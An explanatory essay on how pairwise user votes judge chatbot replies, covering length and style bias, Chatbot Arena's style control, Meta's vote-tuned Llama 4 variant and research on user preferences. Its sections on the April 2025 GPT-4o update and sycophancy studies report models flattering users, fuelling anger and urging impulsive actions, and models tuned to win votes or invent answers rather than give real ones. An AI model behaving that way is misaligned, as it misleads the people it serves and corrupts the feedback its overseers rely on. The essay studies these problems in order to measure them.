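Showing two replies side by side may make their differences in style matter more. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, the psychologist Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. Among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more, $24 against $20.

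Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they see one with 20,000, but anyone can tell without a comparison that a torn cover is bad. When people see the options together, they therefore give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone.

Reply length is probably one of these features. Few people would think an 80-word answer was short if they saw it alone, but it can look thin next to a 250-word one. The same could be true of a plain paragraph next to a page of headings.

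Hsee's result is also somewhat reassuring. The number of entries matters more in a dictionary than the cover, so comparing the two dictionaries helped people judge them. Similarly, the tenant might not notice that one reply lacks a warning about eviction until they see it in the other. The theory predicts that comparison makes differences easier to notice, whether or not they are important. No one seems to have tested this on chat replies. A researcher could have some people rate single replies and others choose between pairs, then check whether length matters more in the pairs.

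The result would matter because people normally see one reply at a time. In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference will affect them when they have only one of them. A new version of an assistant could win comparisons because it writes longer replies, but its users might never notice the extra length after release.

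Length can also affect how people judge a single response. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions and varied the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answers were right, although the answers were no more accurate. Confident wording had a similar effect.

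In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use votes to test accuracy. But a very short answer may leave out something the reader needs, so marking it down isn't always a mistake.

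### Adjusting for length, step by step

Style control adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only feature, the chance that version B beats version A is

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A+\gamma z)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two versions, as before. In the new term, $z$ is how much longer B's reply is than A's, in standard deviations, and $\gamma$ is how much each standard deviation of extra length adds to B's log-odds of winning. The developer measures $z$ for every pair, then estimates $\gamma$ and the strengths together by maximum likelihood. Setting $z$ to zero gives B's estimated win rate if its replies were the same length as A's.

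Suppose B wins 60% of the votes, so its log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) are about 0.405, as in the earlier ranking example. B's replies are typically one standard deviation longer than A's, and in the regression, that extra length adds 0.3 to B's log-odds. Subtracting this leaves 0.105, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

The estimate of 0.3 comes from comparing requests with different length gaps. B might win about 53% of the votes when the two replies are equally long, 60% when its reply is one standard deviation longer, and 67% when it is two standard deviations longer. If B's replies were always longer than A's by the same amount, votes on these two versions alone would not be enough to separate the effect of length from that of anything else B does differently.

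A ranking of many models draws on more data, because the value of length can be estimated from all the other pairs. But this estimate assumes that extra length is worth the same whichever model writes it and whatever the user asked, which is unlikely to be quite true. An extra 200 words might improve a guide to bleeding a radiator, but would probably annoy someone who asked what time zone Lisbon is in.

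### What Chatbot Arena found

Chatbot Arena introduced style control in August 2024. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, adjusted for length and for the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text (*Does style matter?*, 2024).

For each feature, the group divided the difference between the two replies by their total. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts for more between short replies than between long ones. It gives about 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens, but only about 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520. The group then put the features on a common scale to compare their effects.

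Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are all per standard deviation, a reply that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins about 56% of the time. A reply with one standard deviation more lists wins only about 51% of the time.

These coefficients may understate the appeal of formatting, because long replies also tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS adjusted for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. This overlap between features makes their separate effects less certain than the three decimal places suggest.

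The adjustment changed some ranks considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models had shared sixth place, and the adjustment spread them between fourth and 18th. The two that fell were small, cheap models whose high ranks had puzzled people. Claude 3 Opus moved more when the group adjusted for formatting than when it adjusted for length, although length had the larger coefficient. A model's rank depends on its own style as well as on the coefficients, and Opus presumably used much less formatting than its rivals.

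The announcement lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that "rise substantially", but in the overall table the model stayed in sixth place after both adjustments. On the site's harder prompts, Llama 3.1 405B rose from fourth to third, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

### Warmth and emojis

In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort replies into five tones, from very negative ("angry, sarcastic") to very positive ("very cheerful"). The new adjustment lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally.

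Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative tone. The number of emojis made almost no difference once the regression included the other features. Emojis may still have helped a model seem cheerful, in which case the coefficient for tone would include their effect.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so the very positive replies may have won partly because they were longer or came from better models. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena, as the site is now called, suggests that these wins came from people who asked the chatbot to insult them for fun.

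Some of the apparent effect of tone could be an effect of accuracy. One of LMArena's examples of a negative reply responds to a riddle that asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The reply complains about the wording of the question and answers seven, but the correct answer is one. If that reply lost, its tone was probably not the main reason. The example of a very negative reply, however, is correct when it bluntly says that nobody has ever carried Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

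None of the site's features measures how confident a reply sounds, so the reply that wrongly tells the tenant to stop paying rent would lose some credit for its length, headings and sympathy, but not for its confident tone.

### Arena's practice in 2026

Style control now seems to be a standard part of Arena's text ranking. Arena's *FAQ* mentions it in explaining why the site uses the Bradley–Terry formula. The clearest sign that it had become the default is that Arena made an exception for search assistants. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site returned their ranking to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style had different effects there. Someone using a search assistant may want sources and a quick fact more than a long, well-organised answer. LMArena also planned to extend sentiment control to all its categories, but it is unclear whether it did.

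Arena has a newer source of votes that is closer to what a ChatGPT user experiences. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of the ordinary one-model chats on its site into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and it began counting these votes in May. These voters had come to use a chatbot, and their requests were longer and harder than usual and more often involved coding.

Arena found two new biases in these votes, one towards the left-hand reply and one towards models made by the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the formula, just as it does for length.

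The second bias could arise because people prefer a reply in the style they have been reading, or because a model does better when it continues from text much like its own. But if people chose that company's model at the start, they may just like how it writes. The adjustment then removes a real preference, which is sensible when ranking models for everyone but less so when choosing one for a particular person. A developer that compares its current version with a new one halfway through a chat could have a similar problem, since the current version wrote all the earlier replies.

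Scale AI, like Arena, adjusts votes collected during ordinary chats. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found that people who compared replies while using a chat app strongly preferred longer and more heavily formatted ones. Scale AI's ranking adjusts for length, formatting, and how long each reply took to load.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A developer that knows what voters like can tune a model to provide it. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That score ranked second, but Meta had released a different version.

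LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's replies were consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals' and often included emoticons. LMArena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

With style control switched on, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, while the released version was 30 places lower. The Decoder warns that the scores were often very close, so the gap in quality was smaller than 30 places suggests. The two versions may also have differed in substance, but some of the experimental version's appeal probably came from features that style control did not yet measure, since adjusting for tone and emojis later pushed it down further. Style control can only remove the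 effects of features it measures, and tuning a model to win votes will also strengthen unmeasured features that attract votes, such as flattery.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also promised to update its policies. Willison also records that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later acknowledged that the released version ranked lower because it lacked this tuning.

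The rules are now stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires companies that offer a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. If it differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the released model.

Companies can still test several variants anonymously and see the results in private. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made this a central complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the luckiest would be expected to score about two standard errors above its true strength. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. The new votes correct for luck, but a model tuned to a style that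 voters like will keep its advantage.

### When length and layout are real merits

A longer reply is sometimes better because it is longer. If the tenant asks how to complain to the council, numbered steps, a list of evidence to collect and an example letter are more useful than a single paragraph. Style control would attribute part of the longer reply's win to its presentation. LMSYS concedes that its analysis can't rule this out. Its example is a reasoning question, where working through the problem makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

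In the earlier example, extra length was worth 0.3 to version B. Suppose that 0.2 of this came from useful details that only the longer replies had room for, and 0.1 from looking more thorough. The fair adjustment would subtract only 0.1, leaving B with a win rate of about 58% instead of 53%. The votes alone can't show how to divide the 0.3.

Developers should therefore report the raw and adjusted win rates together. The raw rate of 60% estimates how often people would choose B's replies as B normally writes them, while the adjusted rate of 53% estimates how often they would choose them if both versions wrote replies of the same length. The adjusted rate is useful when the developer can easily change the length, because if most of B's lead comes from length, instructing A to write more might achieve nearly as much as replacing it. Neither rate measures accuracy, and style control does not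 penalize a confident 80-word reply for being wrong.

The developer should also report results by type of request. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed Arena's data in *Who Defines "Best"?* and argue that a single overall score often hides how models behave on different kinds of prompts. The value of length could also vary by type of request. If longer replies win easily on requests for guides but lose on quick factual questions, one length coefficient for both would be misleading, and the developer would do better to teach the model when to be brief.

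An experiment can measure the effect of length more reliably than a regression can. The developer could randomly split its users into two groups. One group would compare A's reply with B's normal reply, and the other would compare A's reply with a version of B's cut to the same length as A's, with every fact kept. If B wins 60% of the comparisons in the first group and 58% in the second, the extra words add only two points to B's win rate, not the seven estimated by the regression. Because the split is random, the difference can't come from longer replies going to easier requests.

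Such an experiment needs many votes. With 1,000 votes in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the two win rates is about 4.3 points, so the developer could detect a seven-point effect but not a two-point one. The rewriting is also hard to do well. A model told to shorten the reply about rent might cut the warning about eviction, so someone has to check at least a sample of the rewritten replies. LMSYS said in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting, but Arena does not seem to have published any results.

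Asking voters for their reasons takes less work. After the tenant votes, the screen could offer a few optional buttons, such as "more accurate", "easier to read" and "better tone". If most people who chose B pressed "easier to read", the developer would have some reason to think layout decided those votes. But people often can't say why they prefer something, and someone impressed by a long reply may sincerely call it more accurate. Wu and Aji had judges score accuracy separately from other qualities. This made language models noticeably better at judging facts, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgements.

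## Checking whether the preferred answer served the user

Suppose a tenant asks how to get the boiler running until the engineer comes, and ChatGPT shows two sets of instructions. The tenant picks the shorter one. That vote shows which reply looked better, but not which instructions work, because the tenant hasn't tried either. It also can't show which reply the tenant would endorse next week, after the engineer says they should have left the boiler alone.

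A reply can do well in one of these ways and badly in another. Telling the tenant that they are right to be furious may please them, and an angry letter may even get the boiler fixed, but they may regret sending it when the lease comes up for renewal. A developer that treats the vote as evidence that a reply helped the user, or that the user will still approve of it later, assumes that people can predict these things by reading the reply.

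### Picking a plan and then using it

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested part of that assumption with a website called Planorama. They used 150 multi-step maths problems and 150 multi-step trivia questions, all of which GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans that guided people towards the answer without giving it away. The researchers told the models to make the two plans differ in detail, number of steps and strategy.

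The 126 participants were students and people from online forums. Most of them saw both plans for a question and picked the one they thought would help them solve it more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. The site then gave them one of the two at random, whatever they had picked. They worked through it one step at a time, with a calculator for maths and a Wikipedia search for trivia, and had three minutes to find the answer. The researchers recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took.

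The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts at using a plan. Skilled people may succeed even with a bad plan, so the researchers adjusted for skill with a method from exam design, item response theory. It predicts that a person with skill $\theta$ will answer correctly with a plan of difficulty $\beta$ with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is how sharply the plan separates strong users from weak ones. The researchers fitted this formula together with a similar one for the time people took to reach correct answers. Of two plans for the same question, the one with lower difficulty was more helpful.

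The table shows how often each way of choosing a plan picked the more helpful one. Tossing a coin would score 50%.

| How the plan was chosen | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help users | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models, lowest to highest | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Which plan a GPT-4o agent did better with | 57.3% | 62.7% |

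With 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is about eight points, so the users' choices were not clearly better than guesses.

The measure of helpfulness is also imprecise, because each plan had only about seven attempts. If one plan leads to the right answer 80% of the time and the other 60%, comparing accuracy alone over seven attempts each, with ties split evenly, would identify the better plan only about 79% of the time. So even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%.

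People were also about as fast and accurate with the plan they had picked as with the one they had rejected, a result that doesn't depend on labelling one plan as better. This makes it unlikely that users chose plans that suited them but not other people. A vague question can't explain the result either, because the site asked which plan would help, not just which one they preferred.

Participants tended to favour shorter plans, and for trivia they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question. Longer replies have the advantage on Chatbot Arena, but here a longer plan meant more work for the person choosing. Favouring shorter plans made sense for trivia, where they did help, but for maths none of the features the researchers measured predicted which plan would help.

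In one problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, including four free throws and five two-point shots per game, and people have to find how many three-point shots she averages per game. One plan subtracts her other points from the season total and divides at the end. The other starts with her average of 23 points per game and subtracts 14 for the free throws and two-point shots, which leaves nine points, or three three-point shots. Both plans are correct, and most people picked the first, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right, while everyone who used the second did. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and the GPT-4o agent and found that most came from mistakes in carrying out a sound step, which are hard to foresee when reading a plan.

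The reward models' scores matched people's preferences more often than they matched what helped people. They matched the majority's choice on 53% to 67% of maths questions and 60% to 66% of trivia questions. Training an assistant on these scores could therefore make its plans more appealing without making them more useful.

Comparing plans first seems to have had little effect on success. A third of the participants did not compare plans first but could switch between them while working, though few did. Those who never switched were about as fast and accurate as those who had compared plans. This is weak evidence about the value of seeing alternatives in ChatGPT, because ChatGPT users keep the reply they pick, while participants in Planorama might get the plan they had rejected.

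The results apply most directly to instructions someone has to follow, such as a recipe or the steps for bleeding a radiator. A tenant's letter to a landlord is easier to judge because the tenant can read the finished letter, but they still have to guess how the landlord will react.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

User feedback failed more publicly at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI wrote that it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

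Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on stored questions, and the results generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which the company judges by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to it said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests measured it. The company decided to release the update because of the good test results, despite these testers' misgivings.

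By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and, on Monday 28 April, began the rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The side-by-side votes may have helped the update pass, but there is no published evidence that they caused the flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that a new training signal based on thumbs ratings, together with changes to memory and fresher data, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI did not publish the side-by-side result separately, so outsiders can't tell whether people preferred the new replies when they saw them next to the old ones.

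In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that four employees said people in the A/B test preferred the update's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. "Preferred" could refer to thumbs ratings, choices between paired replies, or both. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but was overruled.

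Later measures, such as return visits, are not always better, since people may come back because an assistant is useful or because it flatters them. The rollback also doesn't prove that most users disliked the update, since the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users. People may enjoy flattery at first and get tired of it after many replies. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

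### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's main promise was to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when an A/B test looks good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and improve its A/B tests;
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback;
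- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment." The post doesn't mention side-by-side votes or say how much they now count in launch decisions. It says OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

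The pressure to please users continued after the rollback. The version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and remained the default for months. GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025 and validated users less, but some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

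### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show how much people like agreement by itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, that isolated the effects of agreement.

In two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of the flattering reply compared with the other one.

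| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 points | −1.34 points |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points | −1.04 points |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points | −0.49 points |

People in the live chat felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Neither the warmth of the reply nor the label changed these effects significantly. Adjusting for style, as Arena does, might therefore leave most of the problem in place.

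People also rated the flattering replies more highly. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports quality ratings about 9% higher in both of its experiments (0.64 points for the imagined conflicts and 0.46 for the live chats). Participants trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. That model also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain why people became less willing to apologise.

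Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings are not a win rate. A flattering reply could do worse next to one that raises the other person's side of the story, because the comparison would make the omission obvious. It could also do better if the balanced reply felt like an accusation. The study measured what people intended to do, so some who felt less like apologising may have apologised anyway.

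People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than chatbots designed to avoid it, a very large difference. Two versions of a commercial assistant would usually differ much less, but a developer could still ask volunteers whether a reply agreed too readily, as well as which reply they preferred.

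*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated models' flattery and agreement on 30 decision tasks and found no substantial trend towards more flattery in newer models. This is some evidence that votes and ratings don't always push models towards flattery. However, developers may have been training against flattery at the same time, so the incentive could still exist.

Some effects may also appear only with repeated use, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports one such effect over time. A person choosing between two replies can hardly judge how the choice might affect their next conversation with a friend.

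### Asking again two days later

A more direct way to learn what people endorse later is to ask them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a browser extension called BITE. When someone discusses a topic such as shopping, travel or homework with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, BITE asks them to rate the conversation. It then monitors their Gmail. If an email on the same topic shares enough words with the conversation, BITE treats this as a sign that the person may have acted on the advice and asks for a second rating. For example, someone who asked about holiday destinations might get the second request when their booking confirmation arrives.

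Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and obtained both ratings for 71 of them, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 cases and rose in eight. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 cases and rose in three.

One participant told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence because ChatGPT had described it, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Later judgements did not always go against the assistant, as another participant rated an answer higher after reading several papers on the subject.

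The evidence for a general decline is weak. Of the five kinds of rating tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and with that many tests, one such result could easily be chance. Taking part may also have affected the participants, since one said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily the assistant affirmed them.

People may also lower their ratings without changing their votes. The tenant might later think less of both drafts and still prefer the blunt one. BITE collected ratings of single conversations, so it can't show how often people would reverse a choice between two replies.

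### The case for trusting the user

This does not mean that experts should choose for users. The tenant knows whether they want to stay in the flat, how the landlord took the last complaint and whether they could bear an argument. An expert reading the two drafts knows this only if the tenant mentioned it. The expert might reasonably mark down the blunt draft as rude, not knowing that this landlord answers only blunt letters.

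Experts also have their own tastes. The computer science students who judged answers about education policy for Zhao and colleagues had unlimited time and still agreed only weakly. If a company let one small team decide what a good answer sounds like, a few employees' preferences would replace those of millions of people. Despite their results, Balepur and colleagues warn that optimising only for measured helpfulness risks producing a paternalistic, "eat your veggies" assistant. They would still let users decide how helpful answers are presented.

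Both sides can cite the GPT-4o episode. Some experts noticed that the model was too eager to validate people, which the user metrics had not shown, while others were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. Users' complaints then helped expose the problem within days. OpenAI responded in part by offering a choice of personalities, which lets someone have a warm assistant without making it everyone's default.

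The argument for letting users choose is strongest when the question is what the tenant wants. It is weaker when the tenant asks whether the law allows them to withhold rent, because wanting an answer to be true doesn't help them judge it. It is also weaker when the reply affects someone else. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the other person in the conflict had no say, though they might have received an apology if the chatbot had been less agreeable.

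### Checks and their costs

Asking again later takes little effort to set up, but it interrupts people a second time, and many won't answer. BITE also needs access to people's chats and email. To limit this, it keeps browsing records on the user's computer and asks permission before sharing any for a particular period. It missed conversations on phones, and it paid its participants. A chat assistant could ask "Did this letter work?" when the tenant next opens the conversation. This needs no access to email, but it misses people who never return to the conversation.

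The answers would cover only the draft the tenant sent, not what the other might have achieved. Comparing tenants who chose different drafts can mislead the developer. Suppose the two drafts work equally well, but 100 tenants have cooperative landlords who fix the boiler 80% of the time and 100 have stubborn ones who fix it 30% of the time. If 80 of the first group send the polite draft and 80 of the second send the blunt one, the polite draft will succeed 70% of the time and the blunt one 40%, a difference that comes from the landlords.

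Planorama avoided this by assigning plans at random, but an assistant can't ask the tenant to choose a letter and then send the other one. The developer could instead run an A/B test and compare the share of boilers fixed in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 60%, it would need answers from about 1,500 people per group. If one person in ten answered, it would need to ask about 15,000 per group, and non-response could bias the result.

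Some outcomes are easier to record than others. A coding assistant, for example, can check whether a program still passes its tests an hour later. Usage records can also reveal effects that don't show up in votes. *Worth the Wait* (2026) found that long waits for an answer made people less likely to keep asking questions, but had no detectable effect on their votes once they had watched the answer being written. Usage records can be ambiguous, though, because a tenant who stops asking about a broken boiler may have given up or may have had it fixed.

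The developer can check accuracy right away by having experts review a sample of the pairs that users voted on, then looking at the pairs where only one reply contains a serious error. If users picked the reply with the error in 90 out of 200 such pairs, their votes are a poor guide to accuracy, whatever the overall win rate. The experts who checked Chatbot Arena votes took about four minutes a pair, and at that pace 1,000 pairs would take 67 hours. Because the developer's experts would be reading users' conversations, the developer would need the permission discussed earlier.

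These checks matter most when the honest answer is disappointing. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, but more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. A developer that relied on satisfaction alone could therefore reward a model for inventing an answer when it lacks the information to give a real one. People were substantially more satisfied with a refusal when it came with an explanation.

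Advice may have no correct answer to check against, but the developer can still test for sycophancy by asking the same question with opposite leanings. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* uses opening messages with opposite leanings for each of its 30 tasks. If two tenants in identical circumstances lean different ways, and an assistant encourages one to move out and the other to stay, it is probably repeating what each wanted to hear. This test requires no users, but someone still has to decide how much agreement is too much, since a good adviser also considers what people want.

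Letting experts block a launch is the quickest remedy to adopt, and it might have stopped the GPT-4o update. It will also delay some good models because a tester dislikes their tone. OpenAI's promise doesn't specify who can object or how strong the objection has to be. A company could pause the launch after an objection while the testers write down what seems wrong and someone designs a test for it. In April 2025, when the objection was that the model was too eager to validate people, OpenAI could have tested before the release whether the new model agreed with mistaken users more often than the old one did.
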